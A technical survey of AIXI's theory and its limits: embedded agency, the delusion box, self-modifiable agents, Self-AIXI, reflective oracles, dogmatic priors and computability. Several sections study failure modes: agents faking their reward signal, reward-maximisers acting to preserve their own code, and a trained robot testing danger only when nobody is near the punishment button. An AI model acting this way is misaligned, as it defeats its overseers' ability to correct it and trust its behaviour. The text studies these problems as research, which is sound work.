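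The universal mixture does contain programs that stop, and AIXI can treat stopping as death. Bensinger's better argument is that these programs get too little weight. A program that reproduces all the percepts so far and then stops when the anvil lands needs an extra rule, and nothing the agent has seen favours that rule. If the rule takes 20 bits, the program starts with about a millionth of the weight of the same program without it. Both programs fit every percept up to the impact equally well, so the ratio doesn't change in time for the agent to avoid the anvil.

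Specialists in AIXI have replied that much of this is ordinary learning. An endless black image with the lowest possible reward could represent death as well as a special symbol would, and some computable environments produce that combination. No learner knows that anvils are dangerous before it has relevant evidence. Many kinds of damage are also equivalent to a different environment. If a wiring fault swaps "on" and "off", action 0 warms the room and action 1 lets it cool, and AIXI can learn this from its percepts.

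This reply even covers some changes to the policy. If the anvil leaves behind a machine that follows a simple computable rule, an environment program can represent this by ignoring the actions it receives from then on and computing what the broken machine does. AIXI still plans as if it will choose the best action at every later step, but in this hypothesis its choices have no effect, so it values the future correctly. The mixture can't represent damage that leaves the agent incomputable, such as an AIXI with slightly altered memories. For most accidents, though, the mixture contains the right hypothesis, and the dispute is about whether that hypothesis gains enough weight in time.

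That depends partly on where the action enters the simulated world. A program that simulates the robot's physics might insert it as the voltage on the processor's output pin, for example. If the anvil crushes the motor, the simulated arm correctly stops moving. But if the anvil crushes the processor, the simulation keeps setting the pin to whatever AIXI chooses, unless the program has an extra rule that prevents it. Even after seeing anvils destroy a hundred other computers, the agent could still give most weight to programs in which its own pin would keep following its choices after an anvil crushed its processor.

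A person in the same position would draw conclusions about themselves from the other machines. Bensinger attributes this to bridge hypotheses, beliefs about how one's own experiences and thoughts correspond to physical processes. AIXI instead has only a fixed rule that identifies its percepts with a program's output. Bensinger does not offer an algorithm for learning bridge hypotheses.

Bensinger's fictional defender suggests training the robot to avoid danger by punishing it whenever it lifts the anvil or approaches a cliff. Bensinger has three objections. The robot would learn what its trainers consider dangerous, which may differ from what is actually dangerous. Small punishments also wouldn't rule out a large reward at the foot of the cliff. And the robot might notice that punishments come only when someone is near the button, then test the cliff when nobody is there. These are good reasons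 not to rely on training alone, but they apply to almost any reward-maximising learner, dualist or not.

The second part of the assumption can fail even when nothing is damaged. For example, a trading partner might measure how hot the agent's processor runs and refuse to deal with an agent that is calculating hard. AIXI chooses only its output symbols, so it cannot choose to compute less.

### The delusion box

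An agent that can alter its own sensors may prefer to change their readings. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, model this with a delusion box, a device between the environment and the agent that can replace any percept with another. The agent controls the box through its actions, each of which combines an ordinary action with a program for the box to run. At first, the program passes every percept through unchanged. A heater controller with a delusion box could set its reward bit to 1 even while the room was freezing.

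Ring and Orseau consider four agents that plan in the same way but value different things.

| Agent | What it values | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | reward | sets the reward to 1 and leaves other information alone |
| Goal seeker | observations that show a goal achieved, the sooner the better | produces those observations |
| Predictor | correct predictions of its own percepts | produces a predictable sequence |
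| Knowledge seeker | percepts that rule out possible environments | avoids constant use |

Of the four agents, only the knowledge seeker doesn't benefit from programming its own input, because it learns nothing from a signal it wrote itself. The goal seeker and the predictor must stop observing the world to benefit, while the reinforcement learner can fake its reward and still observe the world.

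The reinforcement learner doesn't know in advance that there is a box. Let $p$ be the probability it gives to having one, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it expects if a box exists and it doesn't use it. Trying to use the box is worth at least $p$ per step. Acting normally is worth at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$, on the generous assumption that without a box it would always get the maximum reward of 1. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

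$$p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

The threshold is 2/3 for an average reward of 0.5 and about 0.91 for 0.9. Ring and Orseau argue informally for most of their results, but this one follows from the inequality above alone.

The dualist assumption holds in this example. The box is part of the environment, the agent operates it through actions, and the altered signal is the agent's percept. AIXI can learn about the box as it learns about anything else, and it makes no mistake by its own standard. But the reward signal no longer measures what the designer wanted. According to LessWrong's *Delusion box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

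Bill Hibbard's remedy, in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, is to calculate utility from the agent's learned model of the environment and not directly from its percepts. A controller that valued the temperature in its model of the room would gain nothing by faking the reward bit. The remedy requires an accurate model, but Hibbard answers that agents with inaccurate models have simpler problems, like someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. That is fair, but a model can be accurate enough to predict percepts and still contain nothing that corresponds to what the designer cares about.

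### When the environment can rewrite the agent

Ring and Orseau then drop the third part of the assumption. The agent's code becomes part of the environment, which can read it and overwrite it. Each percept includes the code $c_t$ that will choose the next action. AIXI evaluates a future by assuming that it will take the best action at every later step, but the modifiable agent asks what the installed code would do. Without discounting, and with $\xi$ as the agent's predictor, the value of an action becomes

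$$V(h_{<t}a_t) = \sum_{e_t} \xi(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)\,\big[r_t + V\big(h_{1:t}\,c_t(h_{1:t})\big)\big]$$

An action that lets in bad code gets a low value, because that code will select bad actions later. The agent still isn't fully physical, because an infinitely fast computer outside the environment runs its code.

Combined with a delusion box, this makes a reward-maximiser act to preserve itself. In Ring and Orseau's simplest case, the agent's code is either the original or a simpleton that sets its own reward to 0 forever. With the original code, the agent can set its reward to 1. An optimal agent therefore gets a reward of 1 exactly when its code is intact, and behaves just like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its code.

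A survival agent may also stop exploring. Suppose it suspects that its environment deletes its code for one step whenever it takes action 0, then restores the code. Once the suspicion is strong enough, the agent never takes action 0 again, so it would not find out if the action became harmless.

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge seeker may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, because it behaves as intended even when it has a delusion box. This conclusion seems hasty, because an agent that reliably seeks information isn't necessarily doing anything its designers want, and Ring and Orseau give no reason to expect it to be safe.

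Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) approaches the problem through computing power. A real agent can only approximate the values of its actions, though more closely with a better computer. But the standard equations can't properly value an upgrade, or an action that protects the agent from damage, because an agent can't use its limited resources to work out what it would do with greater ones. Hibbard proposes that the agent calculate how well things went over earlier stretches of its history and learn a model that predicts such values. An agent whose results improved after earlier upgrades could then predict that another would help. Damage would be harder to learn about, since the agent's history contains only damage that it survived.

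### One predictor for actions and percepts

A more direct response is to drop the distinction between actions and percepts from the predictor. Joint AIXI applies Solomonoff's universal mixture $\xi_U$ to the whole history, so that one program can explain both the agent's actions and the world's responses. Its prediction for the next percept is

$$\xi^U(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t) = \frac{\xi_U(h_{<t}a_te_t)}{\xi_U(h_{<t}a_t)},$$

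and it plans with these predictions by expectimax, as AIXI does. Wyeth and Hutter note that people usually assumed this design would fail but hadn't proved it.

AIXI updates the weight of a hypothesis based only on how well the hypothesis predicts percepts. Joint AIXI also considers how well the hypothesis predicts the agent's actions, so the agent treats its own choices as evidence about the world.

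Wyeth and Hutter test the idea on perhaps the simplest environment that responds to its agent. There are no observations, and the reward bit copies the action bit. If the actions are 1, 0, 1, 1, the history is 11001111. AIXI's own mixture $\xi$ predicts the rewards well whatever the agent does. The copying rule has some fixed weight $w$ in the mixture and always predicts the reward correctly, so by dominance the mixture gives the whole reward sequence a probability of at least $w$, however long the history gets.

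Joint AIXI has no such guarantee. Wyeth and Hutter apply a theorem about universal prediction by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, which shows that for some sequences of actions the probability $\xi_U$ gives to the copied bit doesn't converge to 1. It falls below some fixed number less than 1 at infinitely many steps. Multiplying infinitely many such factors gives zero, so along one of these sequences

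$$\xi(e_{1:t} \parallel a_{1:t}) \ge w \quad\text{for all } t, \qquad\text{but}\qquad \xi^U(e_{1:t} \parallel a_{1:t}) \to 0$$

Joint AIXI's predictor $\xi^U$ doesn't dominate AIXI's mixture $\xi$, because it doesn't stay above any fixed fraction of $\xi$. Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that $\xi$ doesn't dominate $\xi^U$ either.

It's surprising that a universal predictor can miss a pattern that a child would notice. But $\xi_U$ is only a semimeasure. Normalising its predictions, as Solomonoff proposed, gives

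$$\hat\xi_U(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{\xi_U(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{\sum_{x} \xi_U(x \mid x_{<t})}$$

Wyeth and Hutter prove that, with this change, the predictor learns every deterministic environment in their class that keeps sending percepts. The probability it assigns to the correct next percept converges to 1 for every sequence of actions, including those on which the original mixture fails.

Together, the two results show that the probability missing from the right bit in the original mixture belongs to the possibility that no further bit arrives. It can't have gone to the wrong bit, whose share of the probability tends to zero after rescaling. On these sequences, joint AIXI learns to predict which reward it would get, but repeatedly assigns a substantial probability to the interaction ending first.

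The positive result is weaker than Solomonoff's error bound. It guarantees convergence in the limit but doesn't bound the total error, and it covers only deterministic environments. Wyeth and Hutter doubt the result extends to random environments, though the question is open.

The negative result calls for even more caution, because an adversary picks the actions. No program can generate a bad sequence, because the whole history would then be computable and Solomonoff's bound would apply. In the copying environment, a sensible agent would always choose 1, producing a string of ones that the mixture learns quickly. Joint AIXI's own actions aren't computable in general, so none of this proves that it avoids bad sequences, but nobody has shown that it ever produces one. Joint AIXI lacks a guarantee that AIXI has, and how well it would behave is unknown.

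Wyeth and Hutter mention another mixture that may be more promising. It first converts each joint distribution into an environment, then mixes the environments, weighting each by how well it predicts percepts. The agent's actions no longer shift the weights, although each component may still treat those actions as evidence in its own predictions. This mixture dominates both AIXI's mixture and joint AIXI's, so the copying environment poses no problem for it.

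### Predicting one's own policy

The bad sequences are a threat only because joint AIXI's actions come from a process outside its list of hypotheses. An agent that predicts itself would do better if its own policy were on the list. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues describe such an agent, Self-AIXI, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*. It uses one mixture, $\xi$, to predict percepts and another, $\zeta$, to predict its own actions. $\zeta$ is a weighted sum of policies, and a policy gains weight when it predicts the agent's actions. Because the two mixtures have independent priors, the agent's actions don't count as evidence about the environment, whereas they do for joint AIXI.

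Self-AIXI chooses its action by

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a} Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h_{<t}, a),$$

where $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h_{<t}, a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ now and afterwards behaves as $\zeta$ predicts. AIXI's long alternation of maxima and sums shrinks to a single maximum. The chosen action is at least as good as the predicted policy's average, and $\zeta$ then learns to predict that better choice, so the next comparison starts from a higher standard.

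This also relaxes the third part of the dualist assumption. AIXI assumes it will act optimally for as long as it runs, whereas Self-AIXI predicts its own actions from experience. If a robot has behaved erratically each time its processor overheated, $\zeta$ can learn the pattern, and the agent then assigns a lower value to actions that cause overheating. Like Hibbard's agent, Self-AIXI can learn only from faults it has survived.

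Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's performance converges to AIXI's under two assumptions. The first is that the list of policies includes Self-AIXI's own. The second, which they call being sensible off-policy, limits how much worse the agent's position can get after an action it wouldn't normally take.

The second assumption can fail in the earlier choice between a safe action, which always gives a reward of 0.5, and a risky one, which always gives 1 in environment A (weight 0.4) and 0 in environment B. Let $\gamma = 0.9$, and suppose Self-AIXI is almost certain that it will choose the safe action from then on, whatever happens. It then values the safe action at 0.5 and the risky one at $0.1 \cdot 0.4 + 0.9 \cdot 0.5 = 0.49$, so it chooses the safe action. AIXI values the risky action at 0.67 because it would repeat that action after a reward of 1. Self-AIXI doesn't expect to use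 what it would learn from the risky action, and each safe choice confirms its prediction about itself.

Catt and colleagues exclude this trap by assuming that no single action increases the expected shortfall from optimal play by a factor of $1/\gamma \approx 1.11$ or more. In the example, the risky action raises the shortfall from 0.17 to an average of 0.20, a factor of about 1.18. They conjecture that Self-AIXI satisfies the condition except in exotic cases, but the example doesn't look very exotic.

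Kim and Lee repeat Wyeth's objection that the assumptions in the original proof are unjustified. They make the agent act at random with a small probability $\varepsilon$, which would eventually break the trap above, and prove that this version comes close to optimal in the limit without the extra assumptions. In experiments by Catt and colleagues, a practical approximation of Self-AIXI outperformed an approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two others. These results are encouraging for the method, but results from five environments can't establish whether the theoretical condition holds.

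### Reflective oracles

The other assumption, that an agent's own policy is on its list, is hard to satisfy with ordinary programs. AIXI isn't computable, so it isn't among the computable environments it considers. If two AIXI agents meet, each one's environment contains an incomputable opponent, so realizability fails for both. Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem. Solving it requires a large class of strategies in which each player gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use, and which also contains the best responses to those beliefs.

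The obstacle is the same kind of diagonal argument that Putnam used against computable universal predictors. A program that can consult a prediction of its own behaviour can do the opposite. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that programs can query about whether a given program, which may also consult the oracle, prints 1 with probability above some threshold. It avoids the problem by sometimes answering at random. Suppose a program queries whether it will print 1 with probability above 1/2, then does the opposite of what the answer implies. A definite yes or no would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program prints 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the oracle may give either answer when the probability equals the threshold.

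Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, use reflective oracles to construct a class that contains all computable strategies and the Bayes-optimal strategies for every reasonable prior over the class. They prove that Bayesian players who know the game they are repeating converge to an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, and that players who use Thompson sampling do so in unknown games. In such an equilibrium, no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing strategy alone. The paper also constructs a self-predicting agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy. This construction supplies the class that Self-AIXI was missing.

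A program can approximate these strategies ever more closely, though it can't compute how close it has come. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embedded agency. They see one serious limitation in the agent's unlimited computing power, which leaves it unclear how the theory would treat an agent that improves its own hardware. For the same reason, reflective oracles do little to solve the problem of the robot with the anvil. They let agents reason about each other's strategies, but an agent still has to learn that its strategy depends on a processor that can break.

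### Universes that contain the agent

Orseau and Ring's theory of space-time embedded intelligence goes furthest in removing the boundary. In its most extreme version, the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. The machine can change those bits like any others, so none of the three parts of the dualist assumption remains. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that this seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. It does not guarantee that the bits that make up an agent now will still choose actions at the next step.

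*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* keeps a recognisable agent but includes it in what the agent predicts. Each hypothesis is a universe that describes how the agent's actions and percepts arise together. Joint AIXI is similar, but in this paper reflective oracles place the true universe, including the agent, among the hypotheses. The agent's actions then no longer come from an outside process that might be adversarial, and its predictions converge to the truth along the history that actually occurs.

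These agents also treat their own choices as evidence about others. For example, two copies of one program might play a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. An agent that believes its twin's choice is independent of its own does better by 1 if it defects, whatever the twin does. If it instead believes that the twin will make the same choice as it does with probability $q$, its expected payoff is $3q$ for cooperating and $q + 4(1-q) = 4 - 3q$ for defecting, so cooperating is better when $q > 2/3$.

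Ortega and colleagues showed that treating one's own action as evidence can lead to false beliefs, but their agent differed from the expert who produced the data. When an agent plays against a copy of itself, the copy does tend to choose as the agent chooses, so the agent would be wrong to ignore the correlation. It is harder to know when an opponent is similar enough for this to apply. Universes with similar agents have shorter descriptions, because a second copy of a 1,000-bit program takes only a few extra bits, while an unrelated program may take another 1,000. The paper proves that, under a simplicity prior, the expected similarity between the agent and its environment is therefore always above zero. Such a prior could be badly wrong about a particular stranger, and in a single game the agent would have no chance to correct it.

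Over repeated play, these agents converge to what the paper calls subjective embedded equilibria, in which each agent's policy is close to the best response to its own beliefs. Those beliefs can be wrong about actions the agent doesn't take. For example, an agent may cooperate forever because it expects its partner to respond to defection by defecting, and so never find out whether the partner would have kept cooperating.

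## What the optimality results guarantee, and what they do not

An agent that predicts its own actions can stay wrong forever about actions it never takes, and so can AIXI, which treats its actions as inputs. Several theorems describe AIXI as optimal, but none of them guarantees that it eventually does well in every computable world.

### Four meanings of "optimal"

A policy is Bayes-optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return under the agent's own prior. AIXI has this property by definition, because it maximises value in the universal mixture $\xi$.

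Shane Legg and Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence in 2007 that averages a policy's value over all computable environments, weighted by simplicity. In the notation used so far, with every value taken at the start of the agent's life, the score is

$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi) = \sum_\nu w_\nu V^\pi_\nu = V^\pi_\xi$$

AIXI gets the top score if the test and the agent use the same weights. The equation shows that this result only restates Bayes optimality.

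A policy is Pareto-optimal in a class of environments if no other policy does at least as well in all of them and strictly better in at least one. This definition does not involve the prior. Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto-optimal in the class of all computable environments.

A stronger guarantee is that a policy is self-optimising, which means that in every environment of the class, its average reward approaches the best achievable average as its lifetime grows. Hutter proved that if any policy is self-optimising in a class, then so is the Bayes-optimal policy for a prior over that class. But the class of all computable environments has no self-optimising policy. It contains a world where one first action leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other to a reward of 0 forever, and also a world where the same two actions have the opposite effects. Whichever action an agent takes first, it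 gets a reward of 0 forever in one of these worlds.

The theorem does apply to ergodic MDPs, in which the agent can always get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. But the discounting must also let the agent look further and further ahead over time. With a fixed discount factor of 0.9, rewards more than 44 steps away never matter much, and the guarantee does not hold.

### Why a predictor recovers and an agent may not

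A passive predictor sees the next symbol regardless of what it predicted, so nothing it does can keep it from seeing evidence against a wrong hypothesis. The bound on total error limits how much error a poor prior can cause.

An agent sees only what follows the actions it takes. Along the history AIXI produces, the difference between the value it expects from its own policy and the true value tends to zero. This property, called on-policy convergence, does not guarantee accurate estimates for actions AIXI does not take. An agent that wrongly expects those actions to be bad has no reason to collect the evidence that would correct it.

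### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that this worry is justified. For any computable policy $\pi$, they construct a prior under which AIXI follows $\pi$ because every departure from it looks disastrous.

Suppose $\pi$ leaves the room heater off forever, in a climate where the room is comfortable 30% of the time anyway. Let $\nu$ be an environment that gives the same probabilities as the ordinary universal mixture $\xi$ for as long as the heater stays off. After the first "on", $\nu$ gives a reward of 0 forever. The new prior mixes the two:

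$$\xi' = \tfrac12\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

Every computable environment still has positive weight in $\xi'$, so $\xi'$ is a universal mixture. While the heater stays off, $\nu$ and $\xi$ predict exactly the same percepts, so no observation can change their relative weights. After rescaling, $\nu$ has weight $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and $\xi$ has weight $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, these weights are 10/11 and 1/11, and they stay the same even after a million steps with the heater off.

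| Next action | Value if $\nu$ is right (10/11) | Value under $\xi$ (1/11) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| off, then continue with $\pi$ | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| on | 0 | at most 1 | at most 0.09 |

The agent leaves the heater off, even though switching it on might keep the room comfortable nearly all the time. Any action that departs from $\pi$ is worth at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is less than $\varepsilon$, so following $\pi$ is the only optimal choice as long as the agent expects more than $\varepsilon$ from it. The agent might try the heater in a very cold winter, when it expects almost nothing from following $\pi$.

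This prior is barely worse for prediction, even though it leaves the agent in the cold permanently. Each ordinary environment keeps 1/20 of its former weight, so the bound on total log-loss rises by $\log_2 20$, or about 4.3 bits.

The construction works for any computable policy, including very poor ones. If an agent gets a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, a dogmatic prior can hold it to a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than tossing a coin. Such a prior can also keep the agent on one arm of a slot machine, or in any loop of an MDP that gives some reward. An agent that looks only one step ahead is immune in the prediction task, because losses predicted for the distant future don't affect its choices. Leike and Hutter add that almost any Bayesian agent, not just AIXI, is vulnerable if someone can reweight its prior freely.

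They also describe an indifference prior, for an agent that lives for exactly $m$ steps. Its universal machine reads $m$ random bits before running a program, and flips the agent's $t$-th action whenever the $t$-th bit is 1. Averaged over the random bits, each action has the same consequences as its opposite, so every policy is optimal and the agent's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties. This example is more artificial, because every program on such a machine is longer than $m$ bits and the designer has to know the agent's lifetime in advance.

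### What remains of the scores and rankings

If the Legg–Hutter test and the agent use different universal machines, the agent's score can be almost anything. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score on a test that uses another machine. A test could also put nearly all its weight on an environment that punishes an agent forever if its first action is the one a given AIXI would take, and rewards it forever otherwise. That AIXI would score close to 0, while any agent that started differently would score close to 1. Under some universal mixtures, doing nothing scores almost as high as any policy can.

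The score has another weakness that doesn't depend on the machine. It measures value from the start of life, and discounting makes late rewards negligible. With a discount factor of 0.9, a policy could use a lookup table of AIXI's actions for every possible history of up to 44 steps, then repeat one action forever, and still score within 0.01 of AIXI. The table would be enormous but finite, so the policy is computable.

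Pareto optimality fails for a different reason, which is that every policy has it. To prove this by contradiction, suppose some policy $\tilde\pi$ does at least as well as $\pi$ in every computable environment and better in one of them. The two policies must then choose different actions after some history $h'$ that both can reach. Leike and Hutter construct a "buddy environment" that sends exactly the percepts in $h'$. It then gives a reward of 1 forever if the next action is the one $\pi$ would take, and 0 forever otherwise. In this environment $\pi$ earns more reward than $\tilde\pi$, which contradicts the assumption.

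The buddy environment is computable even if $\pi$ isn't, because its program needs to store only one finite history and one action. If the policies first differ at step 3 and the discount factor is 0.9, $\pi$'s value in that environment is higher by 0.81. The policy that never heats the room has buddy environments too, so it's Pareto-optimal, just as AIXI is. Restricting the class of environments wouldn't help much, since buddy environments need only finitely many hidden states.

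### Can a better prior or more exploration help?

One response is that nobody would choose a dogmatic prior and that a natural universal machine would avoid the problem, but "natural" is hard to define. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to weight machines by how easily they simulate one another and look for a stable distribution, but no such distribution exists. Another idea is to require that the chosen machine and a reference machine can each imitate the other with a short program. But that requires choosing a reference machine, and it may not exclude the heater example. The dogmatic machine needs only about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ extra bits to imitate the ordinary one, which is four bits here. To imitate the dogmatic machine, the ordinary one needs a program that includes a description of $\pi$, which is very short when $\pi$ is "always off".

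I think AIXI's failure to explore enough is a bigger concern than the adversarial construction. In the earlier choice between a safe and a risky action, the prior wasn't adversarial, yet a 20-bit difference in program length was enough to stop AIXI exploring for most of a million-step life. Laurent Orseau had already shown that AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Choosing a natural machine might avoid the worst cases, but AIXI still wouldn't explore enough.

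A more effective response is to make the agent explore more than Bayes optimality requires. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp calculates how much it could expect to learn about its environment. If that amount exceeds a threshold, which shrinks over time, it spends a whole effective horizon gathering information. Otherwise it acts as AIXI would for one step. In the heater example, finding out which part of the prior is right provides about 0.44 bits of information, so BayesExp switches the heater on once the threshold is low enough.

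BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal, which means that the gap between its value and the best achievable value, averaged over all steps so far, tends to zero:

$$\frac1t\sum_{k=1}^{t}\big(V^*_\nu(h_{<k}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<k})\big) \to 0$$

This holds in every computable environment, whatever the universal machine, provided the discount function's effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. A fixed discount factor meets this condition. No agent can meet the stronger requirement, for this class of environments, that the gap itself tend to zero without averaging.

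An agent can fall into an inescapable trap and still satisfy the optimality condition perfectly. The optimal value in the formula is the best the agent can get from where it now is, and nothing it could do in the trap would be any better. BayesExp also has to take some actions even when it assigns a high probability to catastrophe. For example, it turns the heater on while assigning a probability of 10/11 to eternal punishment. Leike and Hutter doubt that weak asymptotic optimality is a good criterion, and leave open what a good one would be.

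Thompson sampling reaches a similar result by chance, if the agent spends a whole effective horizon acting on each environment it draws. In the heater example, each draw has a 1/11 probability of coming from $\xi$ rather than the dogmatic environment. The weights can't change while the heater is off, so this probability stays the same, and 25 draws give a 91% chance of at least one from $\xi$. If the environment drawn rewards heating, the agent tries heating and discovers the truth. Leike proves in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that the expected gap from the optimal value tends to zero under Thompson sampling. Traps remain a problem, because an agent that draws the wrong environment may do something it can't undo.

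### How far AIXI is from being computable

AIXI isn't computable on any universal machine. Suppose a program could compute its actions. An environment could then run that program and give a reward of 0 for as long as the agent acts as AIXI would, then a reward of 1 forever after the first departure. By on-policy convergence, AIXI's expected reward from following its own policy approaches 0. But this environment has some fixed weight $w$ in the mixture and has predicted every percept correctly, so the expected reward from departing is always at least $w$. Once the expected reward from following the policy falls below $w$, AIXI must depart from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

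The arithmetical hierarchy ranks incomputable problems by difficulty. The question "Does this program ever stop?" has the form "Is there a number $k$ such that the program stops within $k$ steps?" You can check any particular $k$ by running the program for $k$ steps. Questions of this form belong to the class $\Sigma^0_1$. Checking larger and larger values of $k$ will eventually confirm a yes, but it can never confirm a no. Questions that begin with "for every $k$" instead, such as whether the program runs forever, belong to $\Pi^0_1$.

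Second-level questions use the two phrases in alternation. "Does this program print infinitely many symbols?" is a $\Pi^0_2$ question because it means "For every $n$, is there a $k$ such that the program has printed $n$ symbols within $k$ steps?" A $\Sigma^0_2$ question starts with "there is" and continues with "for every". Each further alternation adds a level. A question that can be written in both $\Sigma^0_n$ and $\Pi^0_n$ form belongs to $\Delta^0_n$.

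The class $\Delta^0_1$ contains exactly the computable questions. $\Delta^0_2$ contains the limit-computable ones, for which a program can give provisional answers that change only finitely often and end up correct. For example, whether a program stops is limit computable, because a second program can run it and answer "no" until it stops, then switch to "yes". Someone who sees a "no" can't tell whether it's final. An ordinary computer can't approximate anything above this level, even given unlimited time. *On the Computability of AIXI* therefore proposes that any ideal of a perfect agent should at least be limit computable.

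AIXI's value estimates pass this test if we use the recursive definition of value, but its choice of action may not. When two actions have different values, improving approximations eventually show which is higher. But if the values are exactly equal, the approximate ranking may keep switching, and the program may never settle on an action.

The remedy is to accept an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy, one whose value is always within $\varepsilon$ of the best. The program approximates each action's value to within $\varepsilon/2$ and takes the action with the highest estimate, so it no longer needs to detect exact ties. This version of AIXI is limit computable with an infinite horizon, and $\varepsilon$ can shrink towards zero as the agent ages. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017) also uses this method to build a limit-computable version of BayesExp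 that is still weakly asymptotically optimal.

The computability results give an upper limit on how hard each agent is to compute. In most cases, they also show that computing the agent is at least as hard as every problem in some class. These hardness results hold for a specially built environment or universal machine.

| Agent | Exact version is at most | Exact version is at least as hard as | $\varepsilon$-optimal version is at most |
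|---|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment, which never stops | $\Delta^0_2$ | – | $\Delta^0_1$ |
| Knows its environment, which may stop | $\Delta^0_3$ | $\Pi^0_2$ | $\Delta^0_2$ |
| AIXI, recursive value | $\Delta^0_3$ | $\Sigma^0_1$ | $\Delta^0_2$ |
| AIXI, iterative value | $\Delta^0_4$ | $\Pi^0_2$ | $\Delta^0_3$ |

The last row refers to Hutter's original definition, which counts only rewards in futures that never end.

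The abstract of the 2015 conference paper *On the Computability of AIXI* states without qualification that AIXI is not limit computable. The proof supports this only for the iterative definition, with an infinite horizon and one particular universal machine. It shows that computing this version of AIXI is at least as hard as every problem in $\Pi^0_2$, which rules out limit computability.

Leike and Hutter rewrote the journal version around the recursive definition, which they consider the right one, but kept the claim that AIXI is not limit computable in the abstract. For that definition, their table shows only that AIXI is at least as hard as $\Sigma^0_1$. This doesn't rule out limit computability, because the halting problem is just as hard and is limit computable. The $\Pi^0_2$ result for an agent that knows its environment doesn't rule it out either. Its proof needs two actions to tie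 exactly in a specially built environment, and a universal mixture adds many other environments that could break the tie. The two papers therefore leave open whether exact AIXI is limit computable under the recursive definition. Leike and Hutter are more careful in the journal version's discussion, where they claim only to have shown that an $\varepsilon$-approximation is limit computable.

For a designer the difference is small. Limit computability promises that the approximation will eventually be good enough, without any way to tell when.

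### AIXItl: the best provable program within limits

Hutter's first paper on AIXI also described a computable agent, AIXItl, limited to $t$ computation steps per action and programs of at most $l$ bits. It considers programs that output both an action and an estimate of the value they will achieve, because AIXItl can't compute the true values. The estimates must not overstate those values, since a bad program could otherwise output a high estimate.

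Before it starts acting, AIXItl searches all proofs up to a chosen length for proofs that a program never overestimates its own value. It keeps the programs that have such a proof and fit the limit on program length. At each step, it runs every remaining program on the history for at most $t$ computation steps and takes the action with the highest estimate.

There are about $2^l$ programs of up to $l$ bits, so each action takes on the order of $t\cdot 2^l$ steps. With $l = 100$, a computer that performs $10^{18}$ operations per second would need about 40,000 years per action, even if each program used only one operation. The time needed for the initial proof search grows exponentially with the permitted proof length.

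AIXItl is optimal among programs that meet the length and time limits and have a short enough proof that they never overestimate their own value. After every history, its value estimate is at least as high as that of any such program. This excludes programs that act very well but have no short enough proof, and a program that underestimates its value may lose to a worse one with a higher estimate. The proofs also use values under $\xi$, so AIXItl depends on the prior just as AIXI does. With a dogmatic prior, the best provable plan may still be to leave the heater off.

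### AIXI as a yardstick in recent work

Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI could remain a gold standard, but only as a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of universal machine. Recent work uses it both as a gold standard and as a relative theory. *From AGI to ASI* credits AIXI with determining how much to explore, which is correct in the Bayesian sense, but under a dogmatic prior AIXI does not explore at all.

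Several theorems from 2025 and 2026 account for these limits. Kim and Lee's random actions and the Thompson sampling of Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues both add exploration, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* claims only subjective equilibria. Sterkenburg objects to calling practical predictors approximations of the ideal. The objection is even stronger for agents, because a suitable machine can make almost any computable policy look like AIXI.

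## Binary codes that lose nothing

So far the alphabets could be any finite sets, although the heater example wrote everything in bits. An agent with 256 actions could likewise output each action as eight bits. This doesn't change the best performance it can achieve, provided the designer adjusts the discounting to match.

If every percept has its own string of $k$ bits, the chain rule gives the percept's probability as the product of the conditional probabilities of its bits. The total log-loss is the same whether a predictor handles the percept as one symbol or as $k$ bits. The agent only has to wait for the last bit before it acts. Actions need more care because an environment that takes one of 256 actions can't respond to a single bit.

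### Spelling out an action

In *Exact Reduction of Huge Action Spaces in General Reinforcement Learning*, Sultan Majeed and Hutter put a buffer between the agent and the environment. A one-to-one code gives each action its own string of $d$ bits, and the interaction then runs as follows:

1. The agent outputs one bit, and the buffer stores it.
2. Until the buffer has $d$ bits, it answers each one with a dummy percept, which repeats the last observation and has a reward of 0.
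3. After the $d$-th bit, the buffer decodes the action, passes it to the environment and returns the real percept.

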